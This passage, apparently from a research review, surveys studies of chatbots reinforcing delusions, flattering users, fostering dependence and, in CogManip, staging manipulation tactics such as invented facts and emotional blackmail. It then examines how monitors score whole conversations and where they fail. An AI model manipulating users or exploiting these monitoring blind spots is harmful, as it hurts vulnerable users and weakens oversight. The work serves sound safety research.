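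A long conversation may also make it easier for a model to justify a harmful reply. Moore and colleagues read the reasoning that one Qwen model wrote before its replies, and found that it often justified harmful ones by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing. In one case, the model wrote that the romantic story was already well established, then continued to speak as a being brought to life by the user's love. If the written reasoning can be trusted, this is one way that four hundred earlier messages can change a model's next reply.

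The evidence for the rise from 30.0% to 41.1% also has weaknesses. A stretch could count towards the second figure only if at least 350 messages came before it, so the two figures come from different sets of conversations, and very long conversations may be harder to respond to well at any point. The self-harm results come from only 40 stretches from six people. The judge also read the same history as the model, so some of the rise could come from a change in how it judged responses.

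### How newer models compare

Every model Moore and colleagues tested showed less delusional, sycophantic and relationship-building behaviour, and facilitated harm less, than the original chatbots. The table gives the percentage of replies in each category without the extra history.

| Replies from | Delusional | Relationship | Sycophancy | Facilitating harm | Discouraging harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
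| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 62.2% | 11.7% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, replayed | 50.3% | 36.0% | 35.5% | 6.7% | About 22% |
| GPT-5.4, replayed | 15.6% | 11.1% | About 21% | Under 1% | 63.2% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers chose the stretches. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet when it answered the same messages again, the rate of delusional behaviour fell from 86.2% to 50.3%. A model's replies vary between attempts, and the researchers had picked stretches where the first attempt went badly. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the replayed GPT-4o is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

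The improvement is uneven, and a larger or later model does not always give safer replies. Grok 4.20 showed delusional behaviour in 70% of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 built relationships with users in 27.0% of replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) used a different history, a single simulated conversation with a user who believed reality was a computer simulation. They tested models on the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. 404 Media reports that GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the highest risk, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Both studies found a newer GPT model safer than GPT-4o in a conversation that already involved delusions.

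### The same amount of help at different times

Replay shows a model's next reply, but not where the conversation would go after it. To study that, researchers need replies to the model, and most generate them with another language model. Spiral-Bench, a test by Sam Paech, starts conversations from 30 opening messages on topics such as a conspiracy or a feeling of cosmic importance. A language model plays the user for 20 exchanges, and a language model judge marks behaviours by the tested model, such as pushing back, flattering the user and reinforcing a delusion.

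Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, adapted this test to compare ChatGPT's website with the programming interface. Researchers usually send messages through the programming interface, which is quick and cheap, but ordinary users type into a website, where the company may add its own instructions and safety filters. For the website tests, research assistants copied in the simulated user's messages by hand and graded each reply. The study used 14 opening messages, two models and both ways of reaching each model, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 exchanges each.

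The graders gave each instance of a behaviour a strength from 1 to 3, and the table shows the average total per reply.

| Model and interface | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours | Referrals to outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, programming interface | 12.70 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, website | 7.40 | 2.39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5, programming interface | 1.95 | 5.05 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5, website | 2.26 | 3.22 | 0.85 |

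GPT-4o looked worse through the programming interface than on the website, while GPT-5 looked somewhat better, so no simple correction would convert the results of one kind of test into the other. The results also changed over time. Through the programming interface, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour as positive in August 2025, and the reverse in October.

On the website, the two models referred users to outside help about equally often, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth exchange and then declined. GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. If the piano teacher mentioned chest pains in her eighteenth message, an average over the whole conversation would not show which model was more likely to refer her to a doctor.

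Early on, the models also reinforced delusions and raised the emotional stakes to similar degrees. They differed sharply only in the second half of the conversations, so they would have looked about equally safe in a test that stopped after five exchanges.

Each average for the website comes from only 14 conversations, and the standard errors for referrals were 0.37 for GPT-4o and 0.27 for GPT-5, so even the similarity between the two models' totals is uncertain. Both models are also well out of date. The useful result is that two assistants can do the same amount of something in a conversation but behave quite differently as it goes on.

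The simulated user was also unusually easy to lead. Kirgis and colleagues told it to be very trusting and to let the chatbot draw it into delusional thinking. In one conversation, it told GPT-5 that it had called a crisis line, then that it was in an ambulance, and then that it had reached the hospital. GPT-5 responded encouragingly to each update.

### Four ways a conversation can go

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, simulated many more conversations, though shorter ones. They wrote 30 user profiles by combining five conditions, such as depression or mania, with six aims, such as seeking reassurance or permission to do something risky. A Claude model played each user three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of at most ten exchanges. The same model rated how concerning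 each exchange was, from 1 to 10.

Ratings rose on average as the conversations went on, and rose fastest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. But the average hides a good deal of variety. When Weilnhammer and colleagues grouped conversations whose ratings followed a similar course, they found four classes:

- **Low risk:** the ratings stayed low throughout.
- **Gradual escalation:** the ratings climbed over several exchanges.
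- **Early escalation:** the ratings rose after the first exchange and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** the ratings rose and then fell again.

Only gradual escalation fits the usual picture of harm that builds up slowly. A per-message classifier that recognised the behaviour could catch early escalation by the second or third reply. Because assistants sometimes recover, a provider that interrupted at the first bad reply would sometimes stop an assistant that was about to correct itself.

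The classes are not sharply separate. The researchers chose four because that number gave the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer conversations are to their own class than to the nearest other class. Four classes scored 0.323, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.305 for three and 0.293 for five. Many conversations ended early, and the researchers filled in the missing ratings by repeating the last one. When they instead continued these conversations to ten exchanges, 83.5% stayed in the same class.

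The judge's ratings correlated with those of 27 doctors at 0.49, while the doctors' ratings correlated with one another at 0.41, so the judge's ratings are about as good as could be hoped for. The judge rated each exchange on its own, so earlier exchanges couldn't have made it rate later ones as more concerning. But it would also have missed a reply that was concerning only in light of what came before.

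It is harder to tell whether the chatbot or the user caused the rise. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure and could change their approach until they got one, so the score may have risen only because persistent users eventually succeed.

In two further experiments, the researchers edited conversations in which a reply had reached a rating of 7. They first rewrote the user's message just before that reply to be calmer. The new reply was much less concerning, which again shows how much replies depend on the user's latest message. They then restored the user's message, rewrote the chatbot's bad reply instead, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five exchanges, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than without the rewrite, with no clear sign of the effect fading.

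This is experimental evidence that one reply influences later ones, as expected if earlier replies act as examples. But the effect is small, and some of it may have come from the simulated user's reaction to the calmer reply. In a conversation with a real person, this indirect effect would be part of the benefit.

### The order in which tactics appeared

The kind of manipulation can change over a conversation, as well as the amount. In CogManip, Yue and colleagues also had the judge record which of a dialogue's four exchanges each manipulation strategy appeared in. They tested the 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, including shopping decisions, career choices and requests for emotional support.

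| Part of the dialogue | Strategies that were most common |
|---|---|
| Early | Blurring definitions, agreeing with the user's mistakes, blaming the user's attitude for an outside problem |
| Middle | False concessions and promises, invented authority, invented facts |
| Late | Encouraging dependence, emotional blackmail |

Yue and colleagues interpret this as a sequence in which a model first defines the problem, then shapes what the user believes about it, and finally applies emotional pressure. If ordinary assistants followed this sequence, a provider could watch for the first step and prepare for the next.

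The experiment doesn't show that assistants change tactics during ordinary conversations. Every model was given a hidden objective, a description of the user's weaknesses, and an instruction never to mention the objective. Before each reply, the model had to write down whether its last strategy had worked and what it would try next. A model that follows those instructions will tend to change tactics as the conversation goes on, even if it wouldn't otherwise.

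The simulated users were given a 30% to 60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant hit a weakness. The judge was told not to give zeros lightly and that a strategy might begin in the first exchange and take effect in the third, so it may have found a staged plan partly because its instructions suggested one. After adjusting for how strict each human annotator was, the researchers found a correlation of 0.459 between the annotators' total scores and the judge's. This is better evidence for the judge's totals than for the order of the stages it found.

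The objective clearly mattered for at least one model. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points out of 10 and its score for emotional blackmail fell by 1.03. With GPT-5.4, changing the instructions had almost no effect on how well the simulated user resisted. A developer that gives an assistant a sales target should therefore test that combination of model and target. The results are much less informative about the piano teacher, whose assistant has no target and may just be agreeing with her.

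### How short the tests are

Most of these test conversations could take place in a single evening. An earlier study, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tested eight models with scripted 12-exchange conversations. The table converts exchanges into messages to make the conversation lengths comparable.

| Test | Messages in the longest version | Who wrote the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | 8 | A language model |
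| Weilnhammer and colleagues | 20 | A language model |
| *The Psychogenic Machine* | 24 | Researchers' script |
| Lu and colleagues | 30 | A language model |
| Kirgis and colleagues | 40 | A language model |
| Nicholls and colleagues | At least 116 | A simulated conversation |
| Moore and colleagues | About 420 | Real users |

The longest conversation in the logs behind DelusionEval had 5,067 messages, about 12 times as many as the longest replay and more than 600 times as many as a CogManip dialogue. Short tests are realistic for most conversations, since half of those in the logs had 14 messages or fewer. But the conversations that worry people are long ones like Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT, which ran to more than a million words.

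The existing results don't reliably predict behaviour over 5,000 messages. At 6 percentage points per 100 messages, relationship-building behaviour would increase by about 300 points, which is impossible. The increase must level off or even reverse at some point, but no test has run long enough to show when. In a very long conversation, an application may also replace older messages with a summary to save space. *ContextEcho* found, in coding sessions only, that this did not reliably return a model to its usual manner.

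Replay also leaves out how the user would respond to the new model. Suppose a new model tells the piano teacher at message 20 to keep her appointment. She might go, and the next 380 messages would never exist, or she might argue until the model gave in. Replay shows neither, because her next message is still an answer to the old chatbot. This can make a new model look worse than it is, because it is placed in a conversation it would never have created, or better than it is, because nobody pushes back against its good replies.

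The replay in DelusionEval also leaves out parts of the product, such as the company's instructions and any memory of earlier conversations. Moore and colleagues think this may be one reason GPT-4o behaved better in the replay than in the original conversations, and that the test may therefore underestimate the problem in some real chatbots.

A simulated user can respond to what the assistant says, but it has no life outside the conversation. A language model playing a woman with a heart condition has no symptoms, no pupils waiting for her and no sister who notices that she looks pale. It also doesn't come back the next day having thought about the conversation. The doctors who checked Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated messages found 80% of them at least broadly plausible, but they judged one message at a time, and a series of plausible messages can still be implausible as the behavior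 of one person.

Researchers could combine the two methods by starting from several hundred real messages, then letting a simulated user continue the conversation with a new model. The main obstacle is privacy. Moore and colleagues have not released their longer histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details. With its users' consent, an AI company could run the test on the histories it already holds and publish only the results.

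## Scoring a whole conversation

A man looks after his mother, who has dementia, and keeps one long conversation with an AI assistant about her meals, medicines and paperwork. Early on, the assistant names his brother, a day centre and a carers' charity as sources of relief. After 200 ordinary replies, it starts adding remarks such as "You know her routines better than a day centre would." Each remark is mild and may be true.

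To detect manipulation that builds up over a conversation, a provider can score each reply with a classifier and combine the scores, or it can give the whole conversation to an LLM judge. Combining scores is cheaper and easier to check, but it misses anything the classifier didn't pick up in individual replies.

### Rules for combining message scores

An aggregation rule is a formula that turns many message scores into one. Suppose a classifier scores each reply for discouraging outside help. The 200 ordinary replies score 0.10 each, the later ones score 0.25 each, and the application flags any reply that scores 0.70 or more. If *x*ₜ is the score of reply *t*, five common rules give these results:

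| Rule | Formula | Before the drift | After 40 drifting replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Mean | (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₜ) / *t* | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Decayed sum | *D*ₜ = 0.9 × *D*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| Slope over the last 40 replies | Σ(*i* − *ī*)(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) / Σ(*i* − *ī*)² | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative sum | *S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.175) | 0 | 3.00 |

The maximum never reaches 0.70, however long the drift lasts. Using the maximum suits behaviour that is unacceptable even once. Phang and colleagues used it in their trial, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of harmful chatbot behaviour, scores each conversation by whether it contains at least one violation.

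A conversation's maximum score tends to rise with length, because each reply is another chance for a higher score. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated users talked to ten models playing AI companions, and an LLM judge looked for one specified harmful behaviour in each dialogue. The share of unsafe dialogues rose from 9.8% with one reply to 28.1% with seven. This rise doesn't show that the companions behaved worse with each reply, because if every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of seven-reply dialogues would be unsafe (1 − 0.902⁷).

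The mean has the opposite problem, because the 200 ordinary replies dilute the drift. Another 160 drifting replies would be needed to raise it from 0.125 to 0.175, and it can never exceed 0.25. Changing the weights doesn't help much. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that weighted averages have a ceiling, because no average can exceed the largest number in it. A mean also ignores order, so it could not distinguish the two models that Kirgis and colleagues found gave similar numbers of referrals at different times.

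In a decayed sum, older scores count for less. With a decay factor of 0.9, a score from 22 replies ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest. A threshold of 1.75, halfway between the ordinary level and the drifting one, triggers an alarm at the seventh drifting reply. But a single reply scoring 0.9 in the ordinary part would also trigger it by raising the sum from 1.00 to 1.80.

The slope comes from fitting a straight line to recent scores. It peaks at about 0.0056 per reply when half of the 40 replies are drifting, then returns to zero once all 40 are. If an assistant had discouraged outside help from its first reply, its slope would be zero throughout.

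Adding up the scores would be worse than any of these, since 200 harmless replies already total 20. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) shows how length can mislead a test of such rules. In its main evaluation, all the risky sessions had three turns and all the harmless ones had one, so counting messages would have separated them perfectly. When the harmless sessions also had three turns, one version of its score had an AUROC of 0.083. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random risky case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. One component of the score was responding to changes of topic.

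*Peak + Accumulation* instead adds the highest score to measures of how persistent the risk is and how many kinds of risk appear. It caught 90.8% of simulated attacks, with false alarms in 1.2% of ordinary conversations. The attacks were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to trick a model into breaking its rules. They also came from different collections than the ordinary conversations, so some of the success may reflect differences between the collections.

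### The cumulative-sum test

The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test in 1954 for quality control, where a machine may start to run slightly off target without producing any single part that is obviously bad. The rule is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *k*), starting from *S*₀ = 0,

with an alarm when *S*ₜ exceeds *h*. The allowance *k* is subtracted from every score, and *h* sets how much excess the provider will tolerate. A common choice for *k* is halfway between the ordinary level and the level to detect. JMP, a statistics program, does this by default, setting *k* to half the expected shift when it measures scores from their ordinary level. Here that gives *k* = (0.10 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.175.

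Each ordinary reply would then lower the sum by 0.075, but never below zero, so two hundred ordinary replies would not offset drift that comes later. Each drifting reply raises the sum by 0.075. With *h* = 3, the sum reaches exactly 3 at the 40th drifting reply and passes it at the 41st, although no reply has scored above 0.25. An isolated reply scoring 0.9 would add only 0.725, which ten ordinary replies would cancel.

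The choice of *k* assumes a certain score is ordinary. Suppose another man, recently widowed, wants more emotional support, and the assistant's harmless replies to him score 0.20. His sum would rise by 0.025 with each reply and set off a false alarm at the 121st. With the same *k*, a drift that scores 0.15 would never raise the sum. A provider could use a different *k* for each subject, or estimate it from the start of each conversation, but that estimate would treat early manipulation as normal.

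The sum also restarts at zero in each new conversation, unless the provider links them.

### Delay and false alarms

Real scores vary from one reply to the next. Suppose each reply scores either 0 or 0.35, and that two in seven replies score 0.35 in the ordinary part and five in seven during the drift. The averages are still 0.10 and 0.25. Each score now moves the sum up or down by 0.175, except that the sum can't go below zero.

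If the scores are independent, the average waiting times have exact formulas. Let *m* be the number of upward steps needed to pass *h*, which is 18 when *h* = 3. Starting from zero, the average number of ordinary replies before a false alarm is

(7/3) × [(5/3) × (2.5ᵐ − 1) − *m*]

and the average number of drifting replies before a correct alarm is

(7/3) × [*m* − (2/3) × (1 − 0.4ᵐ)].

| *h* | Drifting replies before the alarm | Ordinary replies before a false alarm |
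|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 50 |
| 1 | 12 | 930 |
| 2 | 26 | 232,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 57 million |

Raising *h* increases the delay roughly linearly but reduces false alarms exponentially. A service that scored a million ordinary replies a day would have about 1,070 false alarms a day at *h* = 1, about four a day at *h* = 2, and one every two months at *h* = 3. Setting *h* to 3 is probably more cautious than the man needs.

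Quality engineers call the figures in both columns average run lengths. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021), which applies the test to detect when an observatory's counts go wrong, explains that one can hardly make the run lengths in the first column very short and those in the second very long at the same time. The usual practice is to fix an acceptable rate of false alarms and then detect changes as quickly as that rate allows.

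*SafeDream* (2026), which uses the cumulative sum to detect jailbreaks, cites a 1986 proof that no other method detects a change sooner for the same rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that scores are independent, which they aren't in conversations. Before summing the scores, SafeDream converts each one to log-odds, so a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 counts about as much as one from 0.33 to 0.50.

### Eight behaviours and how they cluster

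In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft argue that a provider can't observe psychological harm directly, because it depends on the user and may take many conversations to develop. They therefore look for eight behaviours in an assistant's replies that could contribute to such harm.

Four concern what the assistant claims to be: conscious, emotional, physically embodied, or possessed of a human past. The others concern its relationship with the user:

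- asking the user to stay or return for the assistant's own sake
- presenting AI as better than human relationships or a replacement for them
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

Akpinar and colleagues generated 47,062 replies with language models and had an LLM judge label them. A human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels and agreed with 92.4% of them. In the best detector, a simple classifier picks out suspicious replies and an LLM judge examines only those. On replies held out for testing, its precision averaged 0.86 and its recall averaged 0.76. Claims of emotion were the hardest to detect, with an F1 below 0.6 for every method.

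The researchers also ran the detector on real conversations. A human reviewer agreed with 96.6% of its flags in a small public set from the delusion logs. Its estimated precision was only 76.3% on excerpts from Replika, where chatbots often narrate physical actions as role-play. The researchers could not estimate recall for either set, because nobody had labelled a representative sample of the replies the detector did not flag.

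In WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chats, the first stage reduced calls to the judge by 97.1%. The two-stage detector flagged 1.5% of replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%, which is hard to understand because the two-stage detector is supposed to flag a reply only if the judge also flags it.

The detector would probably miss the remarks about the day centre because they don't present the assistant as a replacement for anybody. Akpinar and colleagues also warn against using it to judge individual users or conversations. Its flags measure behaviour that might contribute to harm, and the researchers have not yet tested which patterns of flags predict harm.

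The researchers examined 6,237 replies in 705 conversations from Moore and colleagues' DelusionEval to see whether the behaviours cluster. After a reply that asked the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply did the same 7.3 times as often as the average reply. After a reply that claimed emotion, the next reply did so about 3.6 times as often as average. Different behaviours appeared in the same reply between 3.6 and 15.3 times as often as they would if they were independent. The researchers left out privacy violations, which were too rare to measure.

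A behaviour may be more common after it has been detected because one reply influences the next, but differences between conversations could produce the same pattern. Suppose half the conversations show the behaviour in 20% of replies and the other half never show it. The overall rate is 10%, but the rate after a detection is 20%, even if no reply affects another. DelusionEval consists of stretches of conversation chosen because a chatbot had misbehaved in them, so the figures for ordinary conversations may be quite different.

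### Why clustering causes false alarms

Either explanation would make the calculation for the carer's conversation inaccurate. When scores are independent, a score of 0.35 is 2.5 times as likely during the drift as before it (five in seven against two in seven). Each such score therefore multiplies by 2.5 the odds that a drift has begun, and the cumulative sum in effect counts these multiplications.

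Now suppose high scores come in runs because the man sometimes has a bad evening and the assistant comforts him for several replies. Two in seven ordinary replies still score 0.35, but after one high score the chance of another is five in seven. That is also the chance during the drift, so a second high score in a row is no evidence of drift, yet the rule still counts it in full.

With *h* = 3, the average wait for a false alarm falls from 57 million ordinary replies to about 1,100. The service with a million replies a day would go from one false alarm every two months to about 900 a day. In this example, a high score is only 2.5 times as likely as usual after another high score, which is less clustering than Akpinar and colleagues found for any of the seven behaviours they measured. Restoring the average wait to 57 million replies would require raising *h* to about 12, and the alarm would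 then take about 160 drifting replies to go off.

Behaviours that occur together cause a similar error. A reply that says "I'd be lonely without you" might count as both a claim of emotion and a plea to stay, so a rule that adds the eight scores would count the sentence twice. Taking the highest of the eight scores avoids this, but gives no extra weight to a reply that goes wrong in several separate ways.

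A provider can still use the cumulative sum if it sets *h* from real conversations instead of a formula. The provider would run the test on complete ordinary conversations, with the replies in their original order, and raise *h* until false alarms were rare enough. Shuffling the replies or sampling them individually would break up the runs and make the test look far better than it is.

Another method is to predict each score from the previous one and add up only the prediction errors. Statisticians have long studied correlated data of this kind, and *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2017) cites research from as early as 1991. But this method could remove part of the evidence of cumulative manipulation. If the assistant discourages outside help in reply after reply, each new instance is predictable and so adds little to the total.

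### What an LLM judge can find in a transcript

As with the man in debt, some patterns never affect the message scores. In reply 30, the assistant tells the carer that a week of respite care would do him and his mother good. In reply 225, it says that a change of place would upset her, although he has mentioned nothing new about her condition. It mentions the brother, the day centre and the charity in reply 12, but none of them after reply 210. If each reply scores 0.10, the cumulative sum stays at zero.

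An LLM judge with the full transcript has a chance of noticing both. A sensible procedure has several steps:

1. A program numbers the messages.
2. The judge answers specific questions, such as whether the assistant reversed any advice and what reason it gave.
3. For each problem it reports, the judge gives the message numbers and quotes the relevant words.
4. The program checks that the quotations are real.
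5. A fixed rule turns the answers into a label for the conversation.

Liao and colleagues' judge did part of this by listing the offending replies by number, with excerpts. This also makes human review easier, because the reviewer can start with two replies instead of 240.

Models seem to judge conversations much better when asked about a specific behaviour. In Liao and colleagues' main test, the judge was told which behaviour to look for in each dialogue, and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.95. In a later test, models read a dialogue up to its latest reply and classified that reply as safe or as one of 13 categories of harm. Claude Sonnet 5's F1 for manipulation was only 0.34. Three existing safety classifiers, including one from the Llama Guard family, scored zero for manipulation using the study's categories.

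The two tests differ in other ways, and a model can lose points in the second by labelling manipulation as "control". Liao and colleagues also trained a classifier on their own simulated failures, which raised the F1 for manipulation to 0.46. The classifier's F1 for separating safe from unsafe replies was 0.77 on simulated dialogues but 0.59 on *AICompanionBench* (2026), a labelled collection of real conversations with AI companions.

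### Finding what is missing

A judge has more trouble noticing that the day centre has disappeared from the conversation than noticing a bad remark about it, because a missing option leaves no text to point to. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave language models an original document and a copy with parts deleted, and asked what was missing. The models did poorly, even though simply comparing the two texts would solve the task.

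Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a more realistic version. They gave judges the transcript of a medical consultation and a note summarising it, in which a fact had been removed, added or altered. They then compared the judge's score for each flawed note with its score for the correct version. Eight judge designs ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed, where 50% is chance. Asking the same judge eight times or rewording the prompt made little practical difference.

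It helped to have a model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version did this in a single prompt. It caught 36.9% of the notes with missing facts and wrongly flagged 6.2% of correct notes. A version with several steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%, and it cost about ten times as much per note. Neither could reliably detect a missing fact when the note mentioned it again somewhere else.

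The same approach could work for the carer. The judge would list every source of help mentioned in the first 40 exchanges, then check whether the assistant still mentioned each one in the last 40, and whether anything had ruled it out. This is much easier than answering "Has the assistant narrowed his options?", but nobody has shown that it works on long conversations. A clinical note should include the important facts, but an assistant answering a question about porridge has no reason to mention the day centre, so the judge would have to look only at replies where outside help was relevant.

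Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. The doctors noticed missing information about as often as wrong information.

### Very long transcripts

A judge may overlook more details as the text gets longer. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, mixed harmful sentences with harmless ones and asked three models to list the harmful ones. As the text grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the models found a smaller share of them. They were generally best at finding harmful sentences that were overt or near the beginning. This suggests that judges could miss mild remarks late in a conversation, but the models were small even for 2025 and the sentences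 were unrelated to one another. Current judges probably do much better.

More text can also help. In *ObjexMT* (2025), six models tried to infer the user's aim from jailbreak conversations, and all six were more accurate on longer transcripts. Someone's aim becomes clearer as they pursue it, and the same may well be true of cumulative manipulation. But the longest length group included every transcript over 4,000 characters, and the carer's conversation could easily be a hundred times that.

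The amount of computation depends mainly on how often the judge reads the conversation. Reading the carer's conversation once at the end means processing 240 exchanges. Rereading it from the start after every reply raises the total to 28,920, and rereading after every twentieth reply brings it to 1,560. For a conversation as long as the longest in the delusion logs, rereading after every message would mean processing nearly 13 million messages. Software can reuse some of the earlier computation, but a provider would probably still read long conversations only at intervals.

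### Windows and running summaries

Overlapping windows limit how much the judge reads at once. If each window holds 40 exchanges and a new one starts every 20, the carer's conversation needs 11 windows, and the judge reads 440 exchanges in total. Because the windows overlap, any stretch of 20 exchanges lies entirely within at least one of them. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) uses a similar method for social media, joining each post to the nine before it.

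No window contains both reply 30 and reply 225, so the judge cannot compare them. The provider could attach the first 40 exchanges to each later window, which would give the judge a fixed point of comparison but raise the total to 840 exchanges. This works if the important advice came early, but the judge would still miss a promise in reply 90 that reply 225 contradicts.

A running summary lets the judge cover more of the conversation while reading less text. A model updates the summary after every 20 exchanges, and the judge reads it together with the latest exchanges. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) offers some support for this approach. In tasks where a model had to track a changing situation for 100 turns, its accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns when it worked from the full history, but a short, verified summary of the situation preserved its accuracy.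 A judge that tracks which sources of help remain has a similar job, although the model in these tests was doing the task itself rather than judging a conversation.

The summaries in those tests were correct, but a summary of the carer's conversation might not be. If the assistant has suggested several times that his brother is unreliable, the summary may include the line "The user has little family support." The judge then reads the assistant's opinion as background, and the assistant's advice to manage alone looks reasonable. None of these studies measures how often this happens.

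Even professionals lose and distort facts when they summarise. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes that clinicians had written for two public collections of consultations, and every note differed from its transcript in an important way. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. In other cases, clinicians recorded uncertain judgements as fact. For example, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis.

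A table with a row for each source of help would give a judge a better record. Each row would show who first mentioned the source, their exact words, the last reply that mentioned it, and any reason given for rejecting it. The table would also show who made each claim about the brother. The judge could then open the original messages when a row looked suspicious, for example if the last mention was in reply 210 and no reason was given. The table would still miss anything its columns did not cover, so it makes sense to have a judge read some complete transcripts too.

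### Measuring how early a detector works

A detector that flags the carer's conversation after 215 exchanges is more useful than one that flags it after 240, but precision and recall don't reflect this. Researchers who look for signs of illness in social media posts have developed measures that account for delay. In the yearly eRisk competition, systems read each person's writing in order and decide after every item whether to raise an alert. An alert is final, but a system that hasn't raised one can still do so later.

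The competition's original measure is the Early Risk Detection Error, or ERDE. *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) sets out how it worked in the first competition. For each person, a missed case costs 1, a false alarm costs about 0.13, and correctly staying silent costs nothing. A correct alert after *k* items costs

1 − 1 / (1 + *e*ᵏ⁻ᵒ)

where *o* is a deadline. With a deadline of 50, an alert after 45 items costs less than 0.01 and one after 55 costs more than 0.99. Ten messages rarely matter that much.

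Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, therefore also use a measure whose penalty grows more smoothly:

penalty(*k*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + *e*^(−*p*(*k* − 1)))

They set *p* to 0.0078. An alert after the first item has no penalty, and the penalty approaches 1 as *k* grows. A system's speed is 1 minus the median penalty for its correct alerts, and its latency-weighted F1 is its F1 multiplied by its speed.

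In 2025, one task was to identify 102 people with depression among 909 Reddit users. The table shows one entry from each of three teams:

| Team | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median items before a correct alert | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 8 | 0.82 |
| COTECMAR-UTB | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 69 | 0.29 |
| Capy-team | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

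Capy-team's entry immediately flagged everyone who had depression, but its precision was the same as if it had flagged all 909 people. Multiplying by F1 prevents such a system from winning on speed alone. HIT-SCIR's result is impressive, but about one person in nine had depression, and a provider would probably find a far lower rate of cumulative manipulation.

Both measures count from the person's first message. This makes sense if the signs may be present from the start, but the carer's assistant behaved well for the first 200 replies. The cumulative sum with *h* = 3 raises its alarm at reply 241, which gives a penalty of 0.73. If we count from the start of the drift instead, the alarm comes at the 41st reply and the penalty is 0.15. A detector with an F1 of 0.80 that always took this long would have a latency-weighted F1 of 0.21 counting from the first message and 0.68 counting from the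 start of the drift.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) used data in which everyone was already at some risk. The task was to recognise when a person's risk passed a threshold, and most teams did badly on the early detection measures. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) labels individual turns in grooming conversations and counts a warning as successful only if it comes at a turn that shows grooming. By that standard, a warning at the carer's reply 100 would be a mistake, even though the conversation later went wrong.

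*Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark of simulated users whose risk changes over time, counts the days from the start of the risk to the first detection. It compares detectors at the same false-positive rates (1%, 5% and 10%), so a detector can't appear faster just by raising more alarms. This measure is closer to what a provider needs, though a provider would count replies instead of days.

In a simulation, the researchers know when the risk began, but careful readers of the carer's conversation might disagree about it. One might date the drift from reply 201, when the first remark about the day centre appears, and another from reply 215, when the remarks become regular. The alarm at reply 241 then comes at either the 41st drifting reply or the 27th. That difference of 14 replies is larger than many improvements to the detector would make.

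## Scoring one user across separate conversations

The man caring for his mother kept everything in one conversation, but many people open a new one for each question. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories of 766 people, who had an average of 244 conversations each.

Suppose a locksmith has quarrelled with his daughter over a loan. Every five days he opens a new conversation, pastes in her latest message and asks what to write back. He is angry each time, and the assistant always tells him, "You don't have to answer her tonight." That is good advice for an angry man, but by the fourteenth conversation he hasn't answered his daughter for nine weeks. A judge who read any one of these conversations in full would find nothing wrong with it. Unless the assistant has a memory of earlier conversations,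 it has no information about the other thirteen either.

To notice the pattern, a provider needs user-level detection.

### What a history adds

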